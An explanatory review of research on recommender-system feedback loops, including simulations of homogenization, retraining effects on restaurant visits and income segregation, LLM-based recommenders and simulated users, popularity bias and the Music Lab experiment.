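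The known part of an item's utility averages 98% of the total, with little variation, so these users can tell almost exactly how much they would enjoy any item. They need help mainly because they focus on the top of the list. An item in tenth place counts for 0.16 of its known utility and one in hundredth place for 0.025, so the hundredth item must be about 40 times as good as the first to be chosen over it. Chaney and colleagues write that recommenders would be useless to people who knew their utilities fully. In their own model, though, such people would still depend on the ranking, because they would be unlikely to choose a good item far down the list.

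### Six recommenders on two training schedules

Ten new items arrive at every step. Some tastes are common among the 100 users and others are rare, but item attributes are spread about evenly, so even users with rare tastes have something to enjoy. Chaney and colleagues ran each simulation with ten random seeds and averaged the results. They give the length as 1,000 intervals in one place, but both of their schedules add up to 100 steps, or 1,000 items in all.

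They compared the six recommenders below. The last column gives the result for randomly paired users under repeated training. "Excess" means overlap beyond what the same users would have had under ideal recommendations.

| Recommender | What it ranks by | Excess overlap, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Number of times users have chosen the item | Largest |
| Matrix factorization | User and item vectors fitted to past choices | Second largest, level with social filtering |
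| Social filtering | Choices of the user's connections, weighted by learned trust | Second largest, level with matrix factorization |
| Content filtering | Match between item attributes and learned user weights | Smallest of these four, but above zero |
| Random | Chance | No increase |
| Ideal | True utility | Zero by definition |

All six mix new items in among the recommended ones. This stands in for whatever users find elsewhere on the platform or outside it.

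Under the first schedule, users spend 50 steps choosing among new items in random order. The recommender then trains once, and users choose from its lists for another 50 steps. Under the second schedule, the start-up period lasts only ten steps, and the recommender retrains on all the choices so far at each of the remaining 90 steps.

The schedules therefore differ in more than the number of training rounds. The recommender that trains once uses 5,000 choices that users made before seeing any recommendations, while the one that trains repeatedly has only 1,000 such choices at its first training. Users of the recommender that trains once also spend 50 steps with recommendations instead of 90, and it can recommend only the 500 items that existed when it trained. Any of these differences could affect how alike the users become.

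Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2021) note in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* that commercial systems extremely rarely update a model after every new observation, because the infrastructure is hard to build. Chaney and colleagues' simulation retrains less often than that, at each step, after 100 new choices, one per user. How realistic this is depends on what a step stands for. If it stands for a day, the schedule is close to LinkedIn's daily updates, but if it stands for a click, hardly any platform retrains that often.

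### Overlap with the most similar user

For their main comparison, Chaney and colleagues pair each user with the user the recommender represents as most similar, then measure the excess in the Jaccard index of the two users' histories.

When the recommenders trained only once, the excess rose slightly after training and then returned to about zero. With repeated training, it rose above zero for every recommender except the random one and kept growing over the cycles. The table shows the ordering for random pairs, with popularity ranking first, as one would expect of a system that shows everyone the same list.

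In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation to demonstrate an open-source package for such studies. They ran 400 trials per recommender instead of ten, worked from the published description without asking for the original code, and used a somewhat different form of matrix factorization. Their results for users paired by similarity resembled the original results but did not match them exactly. Overlap grew much more with repeated training than with a single training, and random ranking stayed close to the ideal. With a single training, excess overlap rose in most systems, then either fell or kept rising more slowly.

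This is weaker support than it may appear. The published description left several details open, such as whether a new item stayed in a user's list after the step in which it first appeared, so Lucherini and colleagues tried many versions and chose the one whose results came closest to the original. The match shows that the model can produce the reported pattern, but it is little evidence of how often other reasonable readings of the description would do so.

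One of those other readings produced a very different result. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues from the same team report in *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) that they had first paired users by their true preferences. These pairs stay the same throughout the simulation and across recommenders, whereas the original pairs change whenever the recommender retrains. The two versions differ by one line of code among hundreds. When users were paired by true preferences, matrix factorization and content filtering made them less alike than the ideal recommender did, and the ideal recommender made them far more alike than random ranking did.

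A likely reason is that the original pairing partly selects for the outcome it measures. Matrix factorization gives two users similar vectors when they have consumed similar items. Picking the pairs with the most similar vectors therefore tends to pick pairs with high overlap under that recommender, but these pairs are not selected for high overlap under the ideal one. If a teacher pairs students who got nearly the same mark in one exam, their marks in a second exam of the same kind will usually be further apart. With repeated training, this selection happens again at every step, which may explain part of the gap between the two schedules.

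Among random pairs, which the selection does not affect, all four ordinary recommenders still exceeded the ideal. The two findings are compatible. Suppose Ana and Ben love comedy, Cara and Dev love drama, and each watches four films. An ideal recommender shows Ana and Ben the same four comedies and Cara and Dev the same four dramas. Pairs with the same taste have a Jaccard index of 1 and all other pairs have 0, so the average over the six possible pairs is 0.33. A cruder recommender gets everyone to watch the same three hits, plus one film that nobody else watches. Every pair then has an index of 3/5, or 0.6. Compared with the ideal, people with the same taste are less alike, people with different tastes are more alike, and the average is higher.

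On this reading, imperfect personalization reduces the differences between groups without making each group more uniform. The simulation therefore supports worries about a common mainstream more than worries about tight niches.

### Alike compared with what

Chaney and colleagues measure homogenization against ideal recommendations because some overlap is desirable. But when they explain the mechanism, they use a different baseline, describing users as more alike than they would be on the same platform without recommendations.

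The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose like-minded users overlap by 0.05 with random ranking, 0.15 with matrix factorization and 0.25 with ideal recommendations. Matrix factorization makes these users more alike than random ranking does, by 0.10, but less alike than ideal recommendations would, also by 0.10. Both conclusions are correct. The first comparison measures the effect of introducing the recommender, and the second shows whether users overlap more than their tastes would justify.

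*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) compares simulated users with recommendations against a baseline without them. In the baseline, each user consumes increasingly similar items over time, because users generalize from what they have already tried. Recommendations make each user's consumption more varied but also make users more like one another. Someone who measured only the first effect would conclude that the recommender increases diversity.

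Most companies can't realistically use an ideal recommender or go without one. In *Recommendation System Simulations* (2021), Chaney writes that firms cannot deploy an oracle and must work with data that their existing systems have already biased. She asks for comparisons between things a firm could change, such as how often it retrains or how it combines old data with new. These comparisons would be more useful to engineers, but only a comparison with an ideal recommender addresses whether the better of two feasible systems still makes people much more alike than their tastes alone would.

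The Jaccard index also assumes that two items are either identical or unrelated. If Ana and Ben each watch ten superhero films with none in common, their index is 0. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, instead place items on a genre scale. They measure how far users' average genres differ from one another and how widely each user's consumption ranges around their own average. Users count as strongly homogenized when both quantities are low, so that everyone consumes from the same narrow range. By this standard, Ana and Ben are very homogenized. Two people who watch an identical but wide-ranging set of films have a Jaccard index of 1, but would count as less homogenized than Ana and Ben on the genre scale.

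### Lower utility and higher overlap

Chaney and colleagues also compared individual users. For every recommender, users who got less utility relative to the ideal tended to have more excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. They conclude that homogenization reduces users' utility unequally, with people of unusual tastes probably losing most.

The unequal losses are plausible, but a correlation across users does not establish the causal claim. A recommender that models a user's rare taste badly may fill the top of that user's list with items that suit other people. The user then enjoys the items less and also overlaps more with those other people. The poor fit causes both results, and forcing the user's choices to differ from everyone else's would not by itself improve them. A random ranking, for example, produces no excess overlap but is of little help to anyone.

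The way overlap is measured may add to the correlation. A user with rare tastes would share few items with anyone under ideal recommendations, perhaps an overlap of 0.05, so their actual overlap could rise far above the ideal. A user with mainstream tastes might have an ideal overlap of 0.50, which leaves less room for excess. Separating the explanations would require a change that reduced overlap without affecting the accuracy of recommendations. In the paper's brief trial, weighting the training data both raised utility and lowered homogenization, which fits either explanation.

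The model probably understates the losses in one respect. It adds up utilities item by item, so a tenth similar film is worth as much to a user as the first. Chaney and colleagues point out that a varied collection is usually worth more than a repetitive one, and they expect a model that accounted for this to show greater harm.

### Similar overlap, different concentration

Matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized users to a similar degree, but matrix factorization produced a higher Gini coefficient, meaning that consumption was less evenly spread over items. An example with four users, each consuming two items from a catalogue of four, shows how this can happen. In one community, two users consume {a, b} and the other two consume {c, d}. In a second community, all four consume {a, b}. Every user in both communities shares both items with their nearest neighbour, so the overlap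 is 1. The Gini coefficient is 0 in the first community, where two users consume each item, and 0.5 in the second, where nobody consumes c or d.

Random pairs separate these communities, with an average Jaccard index of 0.33 in the first and 1 in the second. In fact, if N users have made choices and c of them chose a given item, the average number of items that two users share is

sum over all items of c × (c − 1), divided by N × (N − 1).

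This formula depends only on how many users chose each item, not on which users did. Since all users in the simulation have consumed the same number of items at any step, the average rises linearly with the Herfindahl index. The Jaccard index for random pairs differs slightly from the number of shared items but follows it closely. Finding that recommenders homogenize the whole population is therefore nearly equivalent to finding that they concentrate consumption on fewer items than ideal recommendations would. Chaney and colleagues list these as separate consequences of the feedback loop, but they are really separate only for the nearest-neighbour pairs, where the choice of pairing causes problems.

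### What the simplifications allow

Fixed preferences suit the paper's main purpose of isolating the loop's effect on behaviour, but they mean the results cannot show whether recommendations make people's tastes more alike. The overlap might grow further if exposure made people like items more, and it could shrink if people got bored with popular items.

The compulsory choice at every step is harder to defend. A simulated user given a poor list must still choose something from it, whereas a real user could close the app, search, or ask a friend. Chaney and colleagues argue that varying the level of activity would not change their results much. In a critique of the field three years later, Chaney was stricter on the related matter of alternatives to recommendations, warning that simulations without them will greatly overstate a recommender's influence. The critique cites an estimate that at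 least 75% of product browsing on Amazon would probably happen without recommendations. The 2018 simulation offers a kind of alternative by mixing new items into each list, but users see them ranked with everything else and cannot search for a particular one.

The ban on repeats suits films better than songs. It also means that each user ends up with a large share of the catalogue, 100 of the 1,000 items. Two people who each picked 100 items at random from 1,000 would share about ten. If they picked from a million, they would share an average of 0.01. The sizes of the overlaps in the simulation therefore do not apply to a large platform, even if the direction of the effect does.

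All users in the simulation also follow the same rule for choosing items. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested 14 such rules against two years of real film ratings from 2,461 people. With a recommender based on similarities between items, the most successful rule was the closest match to the genres people chose for only 25.8% of them. But five of the rules were variants of a single formula, in which the chance of choosing an item falls steeply with its rank, and together these variants fitted best for 54% of people. Average scores for genre match were also close, between 0.842 and 0.871, where 1 is perfect. It therefore seems fair to assume that many people pay some attention to rank, but the test did not examine whether a mixture of rules would produce more or less homogenization.

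Real producers also respond to demand, but the new items in Chaney and colleagues' simulation always come from the same distribution. Lucherini and colleagues added creators who shift their output towards whatever users have just consumed. Over 500 steps, each creator's range of items narrowed even when the ranking was random, and it narrowed more under popularity ranking and social filtering. The Jaccard index can miss this effect on users. If two people follow different creators whose work becomes more alike, their index stays at 0 because they still share no items.

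In *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, Lucherini, Sun and colleagues call the 2018 simulation "a statement about a model and not a real platform". They value it because it isolates a mechanism that is difficult to observe in a live system, where users, items and algorithm all change together. Its results come from simulated users and from recommenders simpler than those now in use. Later simulations, such as those in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, start from records of what real people bought and listened to.

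## How much of the effect comes from retraining

Even a recommender that never learns from its own effects can narrow what people choose, because its first rankings already favour some items. To measure what retraining adds, researchers can run the same recommender twice among the same simulated users, retraining it throughout one run and training it only at the start of the other. If nothing else differs, the gap between the two runs is the effect of retraining. Chaney and colleagues' two training schedules also differ in how long users choose for themselves before any recommendations appear, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

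*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the controlled comparison for restaurants and other food venues in four US metropolitan areas. Retraining caused 55 to 75% of the cases in which a venue lost all its simulated visitors. It also increased or decreased mixing between people of different incomes, depending on the algorithm. Residents in the main simulations always followed the recommendations, so these results show the loop at its strongest.

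### Restaurant trips in four metropolitan areas

The simulation starts from phone location records for October 2016 to March 2017. It follows 4,000 residents in each of Boston, San Francisco and Detroit, and 8,000 in Chicago, drawn equally from four groups based on the median income of their home neighbourhood. Each resident keeps the dates and durations of their real trips, and the simulation changes only where they go to eat. The six-month schedules repeat to cover about three years.

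For each food trip, the system draws a search radius from the actual distances residents travelled to places new to them. It then recommends the 20 highest-scoring venues within that radius that still have room, and the resident picks one with probability proportional to its score. A venue is full for the week once it reaches 1.5 times its actual visits in the corresponding week. Since every trip still takes place, residents use about two-thirds of the total capacity. A recommender can therefore empty a large share of the venues only if most of them had few visits to begin with.

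In the main run, the algorithm retrains every week on the previous four months of trips. In the control run, it keeps what it learned from the first four months of real visits. A venue counts as unvisited if no simulated resident went there in the past three months. If U_in is the unvisited share with retraining and U_out the share without it, both averaged over the last six months, then

loop's share of venue disappearance = (U_in − U_out) / U_in

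The table gives the results for Boston.

| Algorithm | What it ranks by | Unvisited, trained once | Unvisited, retrained | Loop's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | The resident's own past visits | 15.1% | 45.8% | 67% |
| ItemKNN | Similarity to venues the resident has visited | 5.1% | 21.0% | 75% |
| UserKNN | Visits by the people with the most similar histories | 19.3% | 61.8% | 69% |
| Markov | Where everyone goes next from the same area and type of food | 12.0% | 47.1% | 75% |

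Across the four areas, these algorithms left 21 to 71% of venues unvisited with retraining and 5 to 30% without it. LightGCN, a neural network that the researchers ran only in Boston, fell below the retraining range, leaving 17.8% unvisited. Random choice among reachable venues left 3.0% unvisited. The formula attributes these chance losses to the initial ranking. Excluding them would raise the loop's share for UR-POI from 67% to about 72%.

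A restaurant "disappears" when it loses all its simulated customers, which does not mean that it closes. The location data also cover between 65,525 and 290,977 other people in each area, whose visits the simulation leaves unchanged, and some of them may still eat there.

### Why lost venues stay lost

When every resident follows the recommendations, the four-month training window soon contains no food visits that people chose for themselves. The simulated residents have no tastes of their own at this setting, because they choose in proportion to the algorithm's scores. A venue that gets no visits for four months drops out of the recommendations, and then nobody can visit it.

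Suppose a small café gets an average of two visits every four months, arriving at random. The probability of a four-month period with no visits is e^−2, or about 14%. If the recommender is trained only once, the café recovers after an empty period. With retraining, it gets no more visits after its first empty period, and the probability of an empty period within three years (nine periods) is about 73%. This fits the results in Boston, where the unvisited share levelled off within weeks in the control run but kept growing for three years with retraining.

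Any steady supply of independent visits would weaken this ratchet. When Weng and colleagues lowered the adoption rate in Boston to between 25 and 75%, fewer venues went unvisited under every algorithm, because the remaining trips followed people's real schedules. The 55 to 75% figure applies to full adoption. The repeating schedules also leave out much of what changes a city's restaurant trade over three years, such as people moving or new places opening.

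The losses were greatest in neighbourhoods that already had few visits for their size. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a neighbourhood's visits per square kilometre was associated with 48% lower odds that a venue there ended up unvisited. The corresponding reduction for neighbourhood income was only 8%, so venue losses were much more weakly associated with low income than with few visits.

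### Income segregation can rise or fall

Weng and colleagues also measured how evenly the four income groups are represented among the people a resident shares venues with:

segregation = ⅔ × sum over the four groups of |group's share − ¼|

This measure is 0 if each group makes up a quarter of the company and 1 if one group makes up all of it. For shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, it is 0.27. In Boston, residents' actual visits gave an average of 0.291. Accuracy in the table below is a standard score for how high an algorithm ranks the venue a person actually visited next.

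| Algorithm | Accuracy | Segregation, trained once | Segregation, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 0.322 | 0.307 | 0.353 |
| ItemKNN | 0.308 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| UserKNN | 0.271 | 0.250 | 0.225 |
| Markov | 0.066 | 0.209 | 0.182 |

In all four areas, the most accurate algorithm, UR-POI, left people 15 to 21% more segregated than they were in reality, and retraining accounted for 74 to 79% of this increase. The lowest income group was already the most segregated, and in Boston its segregation rose from 0.360 to 0.413. Under UserKNN and Markov, people were less segregated than in reality, and retraining lowered segregation further.

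In every area, the four algorithms rank in the same order by accuracy as by segregation, so Weng and colleagues conclude that more accurate algorithms segregate people more. But the algorithms also rank in this order by how much they rely on a person's own past visits. UR-POI is accurate because people often return to familiar places, and its recommendations keep them returning. An algorithm that predicted well which new places people would like might be accurate without keeping them at familiar ones. LightGCN's results also suggest that accuracy is not the cause, since it was about a third less accurate than UserKNN in Boston but produced almost the same segregation (0.224).

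Less segregation came with more homogenization. Under UserKNN and Markov, residents' visits were 4.4 to 6.2 times as similar to one another as their real visits were. People of different incomes mixed more because the algorithms sent them to the same venues, and other venues lost their visitors.

### Re-ranking towards less popular venues

Weng and colleagues then tested a correction that a platform could add to its existing algorithm. It gives each venue a bonus that shrinks with n, the number of residents who went there in the past four months:

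new score = (1 − λ) × algorithm's score + λ × bonus, where bonus = 1 / log(2 + n)

The system first rescales both the score and the bonus to run from 0 to 1 among the venues it is considering. For example, three venues with 98, 8 and 2 recent visitors might have scores of 1, 0.6 and 0 from the algorithm. Their rescaled bonuses are 0, 0.43 and 1. With λ at 0.35, the new scores are 0.65, 0.54 and 0.35, so the order stays the same but the gaps narrow. With λ at 0.6, the new scores are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and the order reverses.

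For each algorithm in Boston, the researchers chose the largest simulated λ that reduced accuracy by no more than 15%. With these values, venue disappearance fell by 54 to 75%. Under UR-POI, for example, the unvisited share fell from 45.8% to about 19%, close to the 15.1% seen when the algorithm was trained once without the bonus. By the same calculation, the bonus reversed most of the increase from retraining under ItemKNN and roughly all of it under UserKNN and Markov. Segregation fell by 4 to 14% under three of the algorithms and rose by 1% under Markov. These figures come from one simulation per algorithm and cover only Boston.

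The bonus reorders the venues and also evens out their scores, which affects how residents choose among them. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the new order but gave each position on the list its old score. Disappearance fell at least as much under both algorithms they tried, so the new order alone was enough to produce the reduction.

Another method, xQuAD, did much less. It adjusts each person's list to match the share of less popular venues in that person's own history, and it changed disappearance by between −8.7% and +0.9%. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, by Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, reported better results for xQuAD. It kept the popularity of recommended items down over 50 rounds of retraining on film ratings when it had a high weight. Its effect was sometimes slight on sparser data from the review site Epinions.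 The two studies measured different outcomes, which may explain much of the disagreement. The average popularity of recommended items can fall while the least popular items still get no visitors.

### New York and Tokyo

An earlier simulation of visits in New York and Tokyo did not include the trained-once control. In *The urban impact of AI*, Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026) trained seven recommenders on 210 days of check-ins from the location app Foursquare, made by 1,083 people in each city. They then simulated the following 94 days with weekly retraining. Simulated people followed a recommendation with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1. Otherwise they returned to a familiar venue or tried a new one, according to a standard model of human movement.

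The largest changes came from MultiVAE, a neural network. At full adoption in New York, it raised the Gini coefficient of visits across venues by about 47%, to 0.7, although each person's visits became more evenly spread. ItemKNN lowered the coefficient by about 7%. Results for Tokyo were similar. All these comparisons use a city without a recommender as the baseline, so they combine the effect of introducing a recommender with the effect of retraining it.

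Mauro and colleagues varied how often MultiVAE retrained. Daily and weekly retraining gave similar results, with slightly stronger effects for weekly. The researchers suggest that longer gaps give an algorithm more time to amplify biases in old data. If this held for gaps of any length, a recommender that never retrains would be the most harmful, but Weng and colleagues found the opposite for venue disappearance.

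The results may conflict because the simulations keep real choices in their training data for different lengths of time. Mauro and colleagues normally kept all the original check-ins and added the simulated ones. They also tried replacing the oldest check-ins with new ones, which made almost no difference. But they had only 94 days of new check-ins to replace 210 days of old ones, so more than half the original data would have remained if check-ins were spread evenly over time. In the simulation by Weng and colleagues, no real food visits remain in the training data after four months. How much retraining adds may therefore depend more on how much independent behaviour stays in the data than on how often retraining happens.

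### Popularity by chance

Retraining can also make an item's popularity depend partly on luck. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2021) simulated 4,000 users and 200 items. At each step, a matrix factorization system offered every user one item they had not been offered before, recorded whether they took it, and retrained. The system started with only 800 observations, which covered 0.1% of the user-item pairs and averaged four per item.

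When the system always offered the item it predicted a user was most likely to take, the same item could be very popular in one run and unpopular in another. Chance differences in the starting data can cause this. In a simplified case where the system describes each user and each item by a single positive number, it ranks the items in the same order for everyone, and those chance differences decide the order. When the system sometimes offered a random item instead, popularity became much more consistent between runs and closer to the items' true appeal.

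Burghardt and Lerman compared popularity at step 100 of 200. By the last step, every user has been offered every item, so most of the differences between runs should have disappeared. On a large platform, users see only a tiny part of the catalogue, so early luck could matter for much longer. Luck could also have affected the urban results. In Boston, the total share of unvisited venues varied by only a few tenths of a percentage point between runs, but different restaurants could have lost their visitors each time.

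### Recommenders built on language models

Sequential recommenders predict a user's next choice from the order of their past choices. Some newer systems, called generative recommenders, do this by generating a short series of codes that identifies an item, one code at a time, much as a language model generates text. Items can share codes, so a change in how often the model uses one code affects every item that shares it.

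Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, compared the two types in a simulation called RecLoop. It used Amazon data on 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys and games. A language model, Qwen3-8B, played each buyer, using a profile it had written from that person's real purchases. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender offered every buyer five items, the language model picked one, and the recommender retrained. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between buyers' lists in the last cycle, and the Gini coefficient of exposure for toys in the first and last cycles.

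| Recommender | Type | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini, toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Sequential | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 → 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Sequential | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 → 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 → 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 → 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. Their results for office products support this, but their results for toys support it only partly. On toys, OneRec ended with the highest overlap of the four systems, and both generative systems ended with more concentrated exposure than the sequential ones. The generative systems' Gini coefficients rose less, but they started above 0.9 and had little room to rise.

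The generative systems also concentrated their recommendations on fewer of the codes they use to identify items. For office products, the ten most common first codes in TIGER's output rose from 27.0% to 86.6% of recommendations. A larger model seemed to reduce this concentration. After 15 cycles on toys, the 3-billion-parameter version of OneRec used 129 of its 256 first codes, while the 0.5-billion-parameter version used 63.

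Every recommender in RecLoop retrains in every cycle, so the results don't show how much retraining contributes. A sequential system would probably change its recommendations even without retraining, because it takes the user's latest purchases as input each time. Earlier recommendations therefore influence later ones through the purchase history as well as through training. A run in which the system is trained only once would show how much of the narrowing comes from the purchase history alone.

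### Invented attributes in repeated cycles

Language models can also add false information to the training data. In *EchoTrace* (first circulated as *Echoes in the Loop*), Park, Lee and Lee (2026) followed such errors through five cycles. They tested three uses of language models on data about films, books and local businesses: writing user profiles, generating interactions for items that have none, and making the recommendations.

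When the model predicted personal details from 5,400 users' film histories, it got 93% of occupations, 74% of ages and 25% of genders wrong. It labeled many users "film critic", an occupation that isn't in the dataset. Later cycles neither corrected these errors nor made them much worse. The error rate for occupation stayed above 93%, and the share of users the model classified as male rose from 85.9% to 86.8%. Retraining can't have caused much of the error in these attributes, because almost all of it was there from the start. But the tendency to recommend popular items did increase over the cycles.

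Park and colleagues also report that A-LLMRec, which uses a language model to make recommendations, increasingly separated users into two groups in its internal representation. The distance between the groups' centres grew from 3.73 to 9.29. The researchers defined the groups by their final positions and traced them backwards, which can exaggerate such a trend, but LightGCN showed little or no separation under the same procedure. The two groups had almost the same genre tastes and received similarly popular items, so it is unclear whether users would notice any difference.

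For 86 to 92% of users, A-LLMRec gave the most attention to an item in their history that it had recommended earlier. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the system reinforces its own output. But every new item in these histories was a recommendation. When the researchers replaced half of those recommendations with items people had actually chosen, the figure fell to between 45 and 65%. A system that gave the most attention to recent items, whatever their origin, would produce about the same numbers.

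### What simulated users can validate

The users in EchoTrace make no choices, since the simulation logs all or half of the recommended items as consumed. This is enough to trace an error through the data, but not to show whether people would accept the recommendations. A language model that plays a user can at least react to a product's description, and it can respond to a list that no real customer has seen, which a historical log doesn't cover. RecLoop uses the same simulated buyers for every recommender, so it can show that one algorithm narrows exposure faster than another given those buyers' responses.

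Yang and colleagues' simulation cannot show how fast narrowing would happen among real people. They did not check their simulated buyers against real behaviour on the same datasets, and they ran each configuration only once. The simulated buyers must also choose an item in every cycle, like the users in Chaney and colleagues' simulation. Yang and colleagues caution against reading the size of the effects as an estimate for real platforms.

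Changes in taste are harder still to validate. Every five cycles, the language model rewrites each buyer's profile to reflect their simulated purchases. If the recommender has offered mostly one kind of product, the new profile may describe a growing interest in it. That change would result from the model's instructions and would not be evidence that exposure changes what people like. Language models could also share biases that human buyers lack, such as a bias toward well-known brands or polished descriptions. These would push all the simulated buyers' choices in the same direction, which would look like homogenization caused by the recommender.

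One useful test would be to hide some of a person's later purchases and see how often the simulated buyer picks them from a list of alternatives. Ungruh and colleagues checked simpler simulated users in a similar way, comparing 14 choice rules with real film ratings. Passing the purchase test would make a simulated buyer more credible for the sort of lists people already see. But the lists may look quite different after 15 cycles of retraining, and testing responses to those would require showing them to real people.

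## How popular items gain further popularity

Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend already popular items more than users' preferences warrant. It can start when an item gains a small lead by luck, because people and recommenders both use popularity as a sign of quality. In an experiment with 14,341 people, showing them how often others had downloaded each song made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. Simulations suggest that retraining a recommender strengthens popularity bias. But in a large experiment at Netflix, two months of improvements to the recommender moved viewing away from the most popular titles, so the strength of the bias depends a good deal on the algorithm.

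### Two equally good songs

Suppose two equally good songs, A and B, have one click each, and each new click goes to a song with a probability equal to its share of the clicks so far. Each song has a 1/2 chance of getting the first new click. If A gets it, A has two of the three clicks and a 2/3 chance of getting the next. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn, after a version in which someone draws a coloured ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour.

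After two new clicks, A has gained both with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. It has gained neither with the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for gaining exactly one. All three outcomes are therefore equally likely, and the same holds for any number of clicks. Any particular order in which A gets k of n new clicks has the probability

k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

and there are n! / (k! × (n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* gives the long-run result: A's share settles at a random value, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In half of all runs, one of the songs ends up with more than three quarters of the clicks, and in a fifth of runs it gets more than 90%.

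The first few clicks largely determine the final share, as *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) points out. If two songs start with one click each and song A gets eight of the first ten new clicks, A has about a 97% chance of ending up with the majority. Luck matters much less when both songs start with more clicks. If they start with ten each, the chance that either ends up with more than three quarters of the clicks falls from 50% to about 2%. New items have hardly any clicks, so luck affects them most.

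In the urn model, a song with 60% of the clicks gets the next one with probability 0.6, so its expected share stays at 60% rather than growing. Chance separates the songs' shares early on, and each later click is too small a part of the total to change them much.

### Putting the leader first

A site that lists the leading song first pushes it further ahead. Suppose there are two songs, each with a chance of getting the next click proportional to its share of past clicks, and first place doubles a song's weight. A leader with 60% of the clicks then has a weight of 1.2 against 0.4, which gives it a 75% chance of getting the next click. At 75% of the clicks, its chance rises to 86%. Because the leader's chance of getting the next click is always higher than its current share, that share tends towards 100%. The other song still gets clicks, but their number grows only with the square root of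 all clicks, so its share halves each time the combined total quadruples.

Ranking can also lock in a leader even when users ignore past clicks. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, prove that if the chance of a click depends only on the current order of the items, and a higher rank helps an item enough, the order eventually stops changing. In one of their examples, an item's share of clicks is proportional to its fixed appeal plus a bonus for its rank. Suppose song A has an appeal of 3 and song B, the better song, has an appeal of 4, while first place earns a bonus of 2 and second place earns none. A gets 5/9 of the clicks when it leads, and B gets 6/9 when it leads. If they start level and both receive the bonus whenever they are tied, A permanently takes first place in a quarter of runs.

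In those runs, A gets about 56% of the logged clicks, which looks like evidence that A is better. This happens only because the bonus is larger than the difference in appeal. With a bonus below 1, B would get more clicks than A even from second place and would overtake it.

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking with Popularity Bias*, observe that ranking by popularity is a natural choice for a system that cannot measure quality directly. They also describe two sources of popularity bias outside the ranker. Users may themselves favour popular items, either because they take popularity as a hint of quality or because they enjoy a film more when their friends have seen it. Producers with large audiences may also have more money and practice, and so make better items, in which case concentrating audiences on these producers can benefit users in the long run.

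When users favour popular items, clicks become a poor guide to quality. In the model by Tennenholtz and colleagues, an item's attraction is the sum of its quality, popularity and position effects. In the same position, an item with a quality of 0.2 and a popularity effect of 0.5 attracts as many clicks as one with a quality of 0.6 and a popularity effect of 0.1. The paper proves that a recommender cannot always distinguish such items from clicks alone, although it can if the data vary enough. A recommender that does not account for popularity may keep choosing the worse item, and users' total loss then grows in proportion to time.

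### Eight copies of one music market

A real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether a hit song would have been a hit again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several copies of the same market. Visitors to their website, Music Lab, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". Visitors in a world saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, while the independent group saw no counts. Every song started with zero downloads.

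The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group each time. One version showed the songs in a grid, in random order. The other showed them in a single column, with the most downloaded songs first in the eight worlds and a random order for the independent group. The table combines figures from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) and a reanalysis, *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). The last two rows give the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, or between two random halves of the independent group.

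| Measure | Grid in random order | Column sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the top song, eight worlds | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a middling song, eight worlds | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Gini coefficient of downloads, independent group | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Difference in share between worlds | 0.008 | 0.0127 |
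| Difference in share, independent group | 0.005 | 0.004 |

In both versions, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. It also varied more from one world to another. In the sorted version, a song's share of downloads typically differed between two worlds by about 60% of the average share, which was 1/48. Quality still had some effect. Songs that were most popular in the independent group rarely did badly in any world, and the least popular rarely did very well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible.

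The comparison between the grid and the sorted column is less reliable than the comparisons within each version, because the researchers ran the two versions one after the other and the proportion of women among participants rose from 36% to 74%. The increase in unpredictability was also not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p ≈ 0.06). No group saw a list sorted by popularity without the download counts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a song's position from the effect of knowing what other people chose. A platform that hid its counts would remove only the second effect.

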